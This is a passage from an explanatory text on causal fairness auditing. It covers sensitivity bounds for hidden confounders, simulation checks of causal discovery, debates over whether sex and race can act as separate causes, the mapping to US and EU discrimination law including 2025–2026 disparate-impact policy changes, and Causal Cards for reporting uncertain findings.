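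### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis starts by supposing that a hidden cause exists and works out how strong it would have to be to explain the finding. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, adapt a general model of this kind to the direct, indirect and spurious effects of the standard fairness model. Without measured confounders, it limits a hidden cause U as follows:

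1 / [(1 − Γ)p + Γ] ≤ P(u | a) / P(u | do(a)) ≤ 1 / [(1 − 1/Γ)p + 1/Γ]

Here p is the share of people in group a. Learning a person's value of U can change the odds that they belong to group a by a factor of at most Γ. When Γ is 1, U is unrelated to the attribute, so it can't confound the attribute's effect.

Take the bank again, and suppose that neighbourhood is a mediator, so that the whole gap of 22 points looks like an effect of race. The auditor worries about family wealth, which the file doesn't record. The two groups are the same size, so p is 0.5. The table shows what the bank's approval rate could be if every applicant belonged to one group or the other:

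| Γ | Everyone in the first group | Everyone in the second group | Total effect of race, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 32% | 22 |
| 1.5 | 45% to 61.7% | 26.7% to 40% | 5 to 35 |
| 2 | 40.5% to 65.5% | 24% to 48% | −7.5 to 41.5 |

The range first reaches zero at Γ = 1.69. Family wealth could be a hidden cause of exactly this strength. In this example, half of the applicants come from wealthy families, and the first group makes up 63% of the wealthy applicants and 37% of the others. The bank approves 86% of wealthy applicants and nobody else, whatever their race. This produces the same 54% and 32% approval rates, even though race has no effect.

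Few banks are that strict. If wealth raised the chance of approval by 40 points instead of 86, the first group would have to make up 77.5% of the wealthy applicants and 22.5% of the others, which requires a Γ of 3.4. Γ limits how closely the hidden cause is tied to race but not how strongly it affects the outcome, so a break-even value of 1.69 may make the finding look more fragile than it is. By the same method, the direct effect of 10 points could disappear at a Γ of about 1.3.

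An auditor can judge whether such values are plausible by comparing them with a measured variable. In the bank's file, growing up in a wealthy neighbourhood doubles the odds of belonging to the first group, and growing up elsewhere cuts them to a third. A hidden cause could therefore explain the gap if it were as closely tied to race as neighbourhood is and also had a large effect on approvals.

Schröder and colleagues use their bounds to train models as well as to check them. In one simulation with strong hidden confounding, the direct effect was between 0.06 and 0.14 for an ordinary model, 0.05 to 0.06 for a model trained to be fair on the assumption of no hidden confounding, and 0.00 to 0.01 for a model trained using the bounds. An auditor should therefore ask what a developer assumed about hidden confounding before accepting that a model is causally fair. The bounds contained the true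 effects as long as Γ was large enough, but the value needed for real data is unknown.

This model includes hidden causes that link the attribute to the outcome, the mediators or the measured confounders. It omits hidden causes that affect both a mediator and the outcome but are unrelated to the attribute, which are the main threat in an audit of sex. In the firm with the unrecorded skill, men and women are equally skilled, so Γ is 1 and the bounds converge on the false direct effect of −0.5.

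In that case the auditor can set the false effect, −a × s × h, equal to the measured gap and solve for h. The effect of being a man on job grade is a, the average extra skill that goes with each extra grade among people of the same sex is s, and the effect of a unit of skill on pay is h. Suppose men are half a grade higher and seem to earn 0.1 less than women in the same grade. If each extra grade goes with half a unit of skill, then h = 0.4 would explain the entire gap.

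The direction of the bias from a hidden cause matters as much as its size. If men get higher job grades and also seem to earn more than women in the same grade, a skill that raises both grade and pay can't explain the pay gap. It would make the men's advantage look smaller than it is, so the finding is much harder to dismiss.

Extra data can sometimes replace the guess about a hidden cause's strength. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) studies who receives a scarce treatment among the patients who would die without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened to treated patients without treatment, but records from before the treatment existed show how many similar patients died. Suppose 90 out of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50. Only 10 patients would survive untreated, so at least 40 of the 50 treated patients must be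 among the 90, even if the doctors used information missing from the data. The treatment rate among patients who need it is therefore between 44% (40/90) and 56% (50/90).

Suppose doctors treat only 10 out of 100 patients in another racial group with the same risk. That group's rate is between 0% and 11%, so the gap is real no matter what is missing from the data. The bounds are much wider when few patients are at risk. If 30 patients are at risk and 30 are treated, the rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

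Byun and colleagues applied their method to Paxlovid, a COVID-19 treatment, and found a racial gap in treatment. Hidden confounders couldn't explain the gap even if they were as strong as important measured ones. This is strong evidence that patients with the same need were treated unequally. It doesn't show that doctors reacted to race, since the gap could also come from where patients live or how soon they seek care.

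Flaws other than hidden causes are also worth testing. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) calculate how far common fairness measures could be off if some outcomes are wrong, some people are missing or another of the firm's policies affects the outcome. For example, a lender's choice of interest rate affects who repays. All 14 benchmark datasets they examined had at least one of these problems. One model was trained on the Adult dataset to have equal error rates for men and women. Wrong labels for up to 5% of people and another 5% missing were enough for the worst-case gap between those rates to reach its maximum.

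Such an extreme result is possible because women with high incomes make up less than 4% of Adult, so in the worst case the 5% of wrong labels could include all of them. Random errors would do far less damage. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding them one at a time to see which one the conclusion depends on. Their results concern gaps in predictions and error rates rather than learned links, but the advice applies equally well to a causal effect.

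### Testing the audit on simulated data

Simulation lets an auditor see what would happen if the learned graph, or one close to it, were true. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, used it to test common advice about making models fairer, such as removing the protected attribute before training. They worked with six datasets, including Adult and COMPAS:

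1. They ran PC, GES and a third algorithm, SIMY, and listed the graphs in each equivalence class.
2. They fitted equations to each graph and drew 1,000 versions with slightly different weights.
3. They generated new records from these and rejected any that were too far from the real ones.
4. They looked for two versions under which the same advice had different effects on fairness.

They measured fairness by comparing how often a model correctly predicts a good outcome for each group. On Adult, removing gender reduced the gap between men and women by 0.13 under one graph and increased it by 0.09 under another. The paper's main table gives other figures for Adult, but the direction of the change still differs between graphs for two of the three kinds of model. They also tested two methods that adjust a model's decisions after training. One gave consistent results in 5 out of 15 combinations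 of dataset and model, and the other in 2. Fairness varied much less when they tested the feature selection advice on the original datasets, without simulating any neighbours.

These results suggest that modest changes in the data can reverse the effect of a fairness practice, but they don't show that fairness advice depends on the direction of an arrow. Two graphs in the same equivalence class can generate exactly the same data if the equations are flexible enough, and a model trained on the same data makes the same predictions. The differences must therefore come from the weights, or from equations that fit one graph better than another. In some of the pairs that Monjezi and colleagues report, the arrows are all the same. The fit was also poor, since on average only 40% to 53% of the simulated Adult records were close enough to real ones to keep.

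For a causal audit, simulation is more useful as a test of the audit's procedure. The auditor generates data from the learned graph, with a direct effect of known size, then runs the same search and estimates on the simulated data. For the 3% minority whose race affected the outcome only through prior offences, PC would miss the indirect effect in most simulations. An auditor would want to know this before reporting that no such effect exists.

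The auditor can then change the graph slightly by removing the direct link, reversing a doubtful arrow or adding a hidden cause. Monjezi and colleagues assume that there are no hidden causes, but an auditor can still simulate one. If the auditor of the firm with the unrecorded skill simulated a version with such a skill and no direct effect of sex, the search would report a direct link almost every time. The auditor would learn that a firm without direct discrimination could produce the same finding. Simulation can't show which version is true, and it covers only the versions that someone thought to try.

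### When a causal finding is justified

Zanna and colleagues propose labelling each fairness claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. The labels apply to claims rather than whole graphs because the same graph can support one claim well and another badly. They set no numerical thresholds, so the auditor still has to decide what counts as stable.

If a finding is firm, the effect should keep its sign and remain large enough to matter under every graph that the known facts allow. At least one of the algorithms should not share the others' main assumption. Explaining the effect away should require a hidden cause stronger than any that the auditor or the audited organisation can credibly name. The procedure should also give the right answer in simulations with as many records as the audit has. An audit is most likely to meet this standard when the auditor has everything the decision-maker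 saw, for example when the decision-maker is a prosecutor who works only from a written file.

A qualified finding is appropriate when the answer depends on an assumption the auditor can name and defend. For the bank, an auditor could report that race changes the approval rate by 10 points among applicants from the same kind of neighbourhood, unless something unrecorded, such as family wealth, is related to both race and approvals. To report the figure of 22 points, the auditor would also have to assume that race affects where people grow up.

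If defensible graphs give effects with opposite signs, or a weak hidden cause that probably exists could explain the result, the auditor should make no causal finding. Zanna and colleagues rate the Adult example "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" because no path from a protected attribute to salary was fully directed in all three of their graphs. The auditor can still report the gap in income. To conclude that sex has no effect, the auditor would need a range of estimates that stays close to zero even after allowing for plausible hidden causes.

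## Writing the finding: from a learned path to a claim of discrimination

If a finding still holds under other graphs and plausible hidden causes, the auditor has to decide whether to call it discrimination. That depends on what the law prohibits and on which paths are legitimate reasons for a difference. No algorithm can learn from the data which paths are legitimate.

### Which paths are legitimate?

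Among US government employees in 2018, $9,980 of the pay gap between men and women was a direct effect of sex, and $5,126 came through family status, education and work. With the same graph and estimates, discrimination accounts for $9,980 a year if all three are fair reasons to pay people differently, and $15,106 if none of them is.

Kilbertus and colleagues describe two starting points. A sceptic treats every path from the attribute to the decision as a problem unless it runs through a variable that justifies the difference. A "benevolent" auditor accepts every path unless it runs through something people have labelled a proxy. The choice between them decides who has to make the argument when nobody has yet argued over a variable. For example, the sceptic would count the effect of family status on pay as discrimination until the employer defended it, while the benevolent auditor would ignore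 it until somebody objected.

Education is relatively easy to defend, because employers need skills and don't run the schools. But an employer may ask for a degree that the job doesn't require. Zanna and colleagues add that a dataset may record people's education but not their access to it, so the effect of unequal schooling looks like a personal characteristic.

Prior convictions are a harder case. They give a judge some evidence of a person's conduct, but they also depend on whom the police stopped. If officers stop minority civilians more readily, two people who behaved identically can end up with different records. Neighbourhood raises the same problem. An insurer may need it to estimate the risk of floods or burglaries, but a lender who uses it can let decades of segregation affect today's loans.

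The answer also depends on whose conduct the audit covers. Someone auditing a single judge could accept prior convictions as a reason for a longer sentence, but someone auditing the whole criminal justice system couldn't accept them so easily, because the police and the courts produced those convictions.

Zanna and colleagues want analysts to document the assumptions, and they suggest that judgements about paths may also need input from experts in the field, lawyers and the people affected. They don't say who decides when these groups disagree. In a lawsuit, the court decides. In a voluntary audit, it may well be the organisation paying for the audit, which has an interest in calling most paths legitimate. An auditor can limit this problem by having everyone classify the paths before seeing any estimates, and by reporting the result under both classifications where people still disagree.

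### The objection that sex and race are not separate causes

All of this assumes that sex and education are separate, so that sex can affect pay "through" education. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this assumption is mistaken and that better data wouldn't fix it.

They criticize modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a graph stands for a separate mechanism that could be changed without changing the others. Direct effects depend on this assumption. For example, an analyst who imagines changing university applicants' sex but not their choice of department assumes that being a woman, or applying to study mathematics, would still mean what it does now.

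Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. They compare sex to being Catholic. Going to Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what being Catholic consists of, so they are neither causes nor effects of it. Some Catholics never go to Mass, so churchgoing can vary from person to person. But it is unclear what "the effect of Catholicism" would mean if Mass, the Pope and the resurrection were all held fixed.

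Similarly, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society. If equal numbers of women and men applied to study mathematics, sex would mean something different. We couldn't necessarily use admission rates in that imaginary world to judge whether today's admissions are discriminatory.

To explain why sex shouldn't be treated as just a physical trait, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't wrong in the way that sex discrimination is, because nothing else in people's lives depends on their earlobes. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would start to look like discrimination. On this view, the "indirect effects" of sex make the direct effect discriminatory, so an analyst who separates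 the two removes the reason for caring about the direct effect.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had already called the counterfactual model of discrimination wrong for both law and social science. Neither work rejects the study of discrimination, and the 2020 paper proposes diagrams that show what makes up a social category.

The objection matters for causal discovery because an algorithm may draw an arrow between two columns that are related by definition, even though the link between them has no correct direction. In the Adult dataset, for example, the relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife", and being male is part of what "husband" means. PC's graph in the study by Zanna and colleagues nevertheless contains a path from sex to salary through that column. Readers can accept that this path doesn't describe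 a mechanism even if they doubt what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say about mathematics.

### What defenders of causal tests reply

In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) argues that researchers can test for racial discrimination by changing a signal of race rather than race itself. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés under typically Black or typically white names and counted the callbacks. They chose the names from birth certificates, then surveyed people to see which race they associated with each name. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately Black names, because the people surveyed didn't perceive them that way.

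The names affected the callbacks. If they differ only in what they convey about race, employers were treating applicants differently by race, whatever race ultimately is. (A name that also suggests a poor background would spoil the test.)

Weinberger also argues that a social construct can have effects of its own. An authentic painting sells for far more than a nearly identical forgery purely because of how people value art. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes, but a researcher could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer.

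Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a society in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. An observer who studied only the effect of capes would miss the hierarchy that gives the capes their meaning. Weinberger agrees, but points out that putting a cape on a commoner is still a good way to find out whether people treat Royals differently.

He accepts that some comparisons can't be settled this way. Suppose a firm fires a man for being married to a man. If the comparison is with a woman married to a man, the firm treated him differently because of his sex. If it is with a woman married to a woman, it didn't. Nothing about the employee shows which comparison is right, because that depends on what the law against sex discrimination is meant to cover. (In 2020 the US Supreme Court ruled that such a firing is sex discrimination.)

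Weinberger's defence works best for the direct link from the attribute to the decision, where somebody perceives a signal and reacts to it. He acknowledges that redlining, which relies on proxies, and broad social patterns are more complicated. An arrow from race to neighbourhood or education summarises many people's actions over decades, so there is no single signal to change. The direct link in a learned graph therefore has a clear meaning if someone could test it by changing a name on a file, but the meaning of the indirect paths is more doubtful.

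Auditors can avoid much of this dispute by describing what the organisation did. For example, they could write, "Among applicants who grew up in the same kind of neighbourhood, the bank approves one racial group at a rate 10 percentage points lower than the other." This makes no claim about race in isolation and is easier for a bank manager to understand than a natural direct effect.

### How the legal categories differ from the causal ones

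US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact arises when a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that the business needs it. Plečko and Bareinboim try to express both doctrines with causal graphs. They connect disparate treatment with the direct effect, because one legal test is whether a "similarly situated" person from another group would have been treated the same way. They connect disparate impact with the parts of a gap between groups that business necessity doesn't justify.

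EU law has a similar pair. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment, on grounds such as sex or ethnic origin, than someone else gets in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination arises when a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The names suggest that these correspond to direct and indirect effects, but they often don't:

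| What happens | In the causal graph | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter marks women down | Direct effect | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination |
| A firm uses a strength test that the auditor's file omits | Direct effect | Disparate impact, unless the job requires it | Indirect discrimination, unless justified |
| A firm rejects applicants because they are pregnant | Indirect effect | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination |
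| A firm avoids a neighbourhood in order to avoid an ethnic group | Indirect effect | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination |
| A firm uses neighbourhood for other reasons, and shared history links it to race | Spurious effect | Disparate impact, unless the business needs it | Indirect discrimination, unless justified |

The strength test counts as a direct effect only because the file has no column for it, not because of anything the firm did.

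In the pregnancy case, the causal path has a mediator, but the law treats the discrimination as direct. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. The US Congress had amended employment law to similar effect in 1978.

Motive can have the same result. In the *CHEZ* case (2015), the Court of Justice considered an electricity company that hung its meters about six metres up in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, and within reach elsewhere. The court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin. A graph of the company's rule would show ethnicity affecting meter height only through the district.

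An average effect of zero isn't a legal defence either. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that Title VII, the US law on employment discrimination, forbids an employer to let sex be "a motivating factor" in a decision, even if other factors played a part. At the startup whose hiring rule favoured young men and older women, sex had a natural direct effect of zero, but the startup used it in every decision.

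The cause in a legal claim can also differ from the cause in a causal graph. Plečko and Bareinboim cite *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 Supreme Court case about housing, to show that claimants often need a strong causal connection, but that connection is between the organisation's practice and the disparity. In a causal graph of loan applicants, race is the cause, and the bank's practice is the process that turns the applicants' characteristics into decisions, not a variable.

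The bank in our example approves 54% of one racial group and 32% of the other. If it stopped considering neighbourhood, this 22-point gap would fall to 10 points, provided no unrecorded factor is involved. The practice therefore causes 12 points of the gap, whether neighbourhood is a mediator or a confounder. If the graph shows neighbourhood as a confounder, the auditor will label those 12 points "spurious", which a reader could easily take to mean lawful. But a rejected applicant could still challenge the practice as disparate impact, and the bank would have to justify it.

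### US policy since 2025, and what auditors have to show

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, explains that the order directs all federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

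That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. It did so without asking for public comment, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. By June 2026, the Interior, Transportation and Agriculture departments had issued similar rules, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The Education Department followed in July, ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

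The Justice Department announced in June 2026 that employment guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional. Under its opinion, claimants must show that a specific hiring practice directly caused the unequal outcomes, and they must identify an alternative that would work equally well for the employer and produce less inequality. An employer need only show that the practice is useful or reasonable, or that it has a legitimate business aim. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

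Disparate impact remains part of US law, however. The opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private claims or claims under state law, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains. Seyfarth Shaw sees an opportunity for private lawsuits over electronic hiring tools. The Supreme Court is also due to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the Court's decision could affect employment law.

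The change in policy makes the direct link more important to both sides, because federal agencies now focus on intentional discrimination. They can still use data on unequal outcomes as evidence of intent, which the Title VI rule explicitly allows, according to the National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability*. A claimant might therefore present a learned direct link as evidence of intent, and an employer might present a graph without one as evidence of innocence.

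A direct link in a learned graph does not prove intent, because a column missing from the data can produce one when nobody intended anything. The absence of a link does not rule out discrimination either, because a weak statistical test can delete a real one. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) reports that some Supreme Court justices define disparate treatment as an outcome caused by race. If courts adopt that definition, an error in a causal study could decide a case.

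Some audit rules don't require a causal graph. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit, in which the auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race. The EU's AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems to be examined for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't prescribe a causal method. Comparing selection rates can't explain a gap, but it doesn't rely on a learned graph, so errors in such a graph can't affect the result.

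### What happens when someone acts on a wrong graph

The studies of Adult, COMPAS and liver transplants were research exercises, and they don't report what happened when an organisation acted on a learned graph. We can at least work out what would happen at the invented firms from earlier sections, because we know the truth about them.

Suppose a firm promotes men a grade higher than equally skilled women and then pays everyone by grade and skill. Men earn 1 more than women on average, but 0.5 less than women in the same grade. Because the auditor's data don't include skill, the auditor infers a false direct link from sex to pay and accuses the firm of underpaying men. If the firm responds to the audit by giving every man a rise of 0.5, the average pay gap grows from 1 to 1.5, and the firm still promotes men ahead of equally skilled women.

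A false link in the other direction can lead a firm to create discrimination where there was none. The firm that pays for experience and ignores sex appeared to underpay women by 0.3 because the auditor had only rough questionnaire answers. If the firm raised women's pay by 0.3, women would earn more than men with the same experience.

Another firm pays women 0.5 less than equally trained men, but the women are better trained, so the gap doesn't show up in average pay. PC deletes the link between sex and pay, and the auditor clears the firm. Each woman still loses 0.5. If men later catch up in training, a gap of 0.5 will appear in average pay, even though the auditor reported that sex doesn't affect pay.

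These mistakes are most likely to affect small groups, because a test needs many more records to detect the same gap for them. So when an auditor reports "no link" for several groups, that result is least reliable for the smallest group.

**A mediator mistaken for a confounder.** Suppose race affects where the bank's applicants grew up, but the auditor's graph shows neighbourhood as a confounder. The auditor reports that race changes the approval rate by 10 points. The bank responds by applying the second group's approval rates to everyone, which leaves a gap of 12 points. More than half of the original effect of race remains, but an auditor relying on the graph would conclude that the bank has solved the problem.

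The opposite mistake can lead to overcorrection. If neighbourhood is a confounder but the auditor treats it as a mediator, the auditor will tell the bank that race accounts for all 22 points. To equalise the two groups' approval rates, the bank would have to approve second-group applicants at a rate 12 points higher than first-group applicants from the same kind of neighbourhood. It would then be deciding by race again, this time in favour of the second group, and a court could well call that disparate treatment.

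How much certainty an auditor needs depends on how the finding will be used. If a doubtful direct link only leads someone to request more records, a mistake wastes some staff time. A mistake does far more harm if it leads the firm to change everyone's pay or a regulator to impose a fine. Clearing an organisation deserves the same caution, since people rarely look again at a problem they think they have ruled out.

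### Causal humility and Causal Cards

Zanna and colleagues are concerned that when a result depends on one algorithm and a particular set of columns, those qualifications are lost by the time a summary reaches a compliance team. They use "causal authority" for the weight an institution gives to a causal explanation when it assigns blame or approves a system. Their principle of causal humility is that this weight should be proportional to the evidence.

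Causal humility means disclosing the assumptions that could change the conclusion and letting others challenge them. It also means accepting "unresolved" as a proper audit result and explaining how the uncertainty affected the action taken. An institution can still act before it is certain. Zanna and colleagues think uncertainty can justify extra precautions when serious harm is possible.

Their comparison of three algorithms on the Adult data shows how easily a sentence can claim too much. GES found no directed path from race to salary, which someone might summarise like this:

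> Race does not affect salary.

A more accurate version would be:

> GES found no directed path from race to salary in the Adult data. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, did not settle whether one exists. The data do not include inherited wealth or unequal access to education.

The short version is a claim about the world, but the auditor has only the result of a search. The longer version describes that result and gives a critic something specific to challenge.

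The purpose of a Causal Card is to keep such details attached to the finding. It has six fields, filled in here for the bank:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision context and fairness claim | 1,000 loan applicants in two racial groups of equal size. The claim is that race affects approval. |
| Causal representation | Two graphs, one with neighbourhood as a mediator and one with it as a confounder. Both include a direct link from race to approval. |
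| Consequential assumptions and omissions | No hidden common causes. The file doesn't record family wealth, which could be related to both race and approval. |
| Stability and contestability | The direct effect is 10 points under both graphs, but the total effect is 22 or 10. A fairly weak hidden cause could explain the direct effect. |
| Epistemic status | Direct effect: assumption-sensitive. Total effect: unresolved. |
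| Governance response | Collect data on family wealth for a sample of applicants. Ask the bank to justify its use of neighbourhood. Don't certify the bank as fair in the meantime. |

The remaining status, "stable", is for claims that hold under all the plausible alternatives. The direct effect might be called stable if the sample showed that family wealth made no difference. The total effect wouldn't, because data on wealth can't show whether race affected where people grew up.

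The last two fields are separate because the bank might reasonably stop using neighbourhood while the total effect is still unresolved, for example if another measure predicts repayment just as well. That decision wouldn't make the causal claim any more certain, and the card shouldn't suggest that it does.

Zanna and colleagues didn't test the cards with analysts, auditors, managers or the people affected by decisions, so nobody knows yet whether readers would understand the statuses or act on them. The cards also take time and expertise to complete. A busy compliance team might copy the same list of omissions from one card to the next, or read only the status.

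The status depends on which alternative graphs the auditor considers plausible, and Zanna and colleagues give no general rule for choosing them. An auditor can make almost any finding look stable by leaving out graphs that would undermine it, or unresolved by including far-fetched ones. Zanna and colleagues warn that institutions may play down uncertainty when they want a system approved and emphasise it when they want to put off fixing one. They ask auditors to state why they excluded a graph and, where possible, what evidence would resolve an open question. For the bank's direct effect, that evidence is data on family wealth, so the bank would have to explain leaving the question open for years without collecting any.
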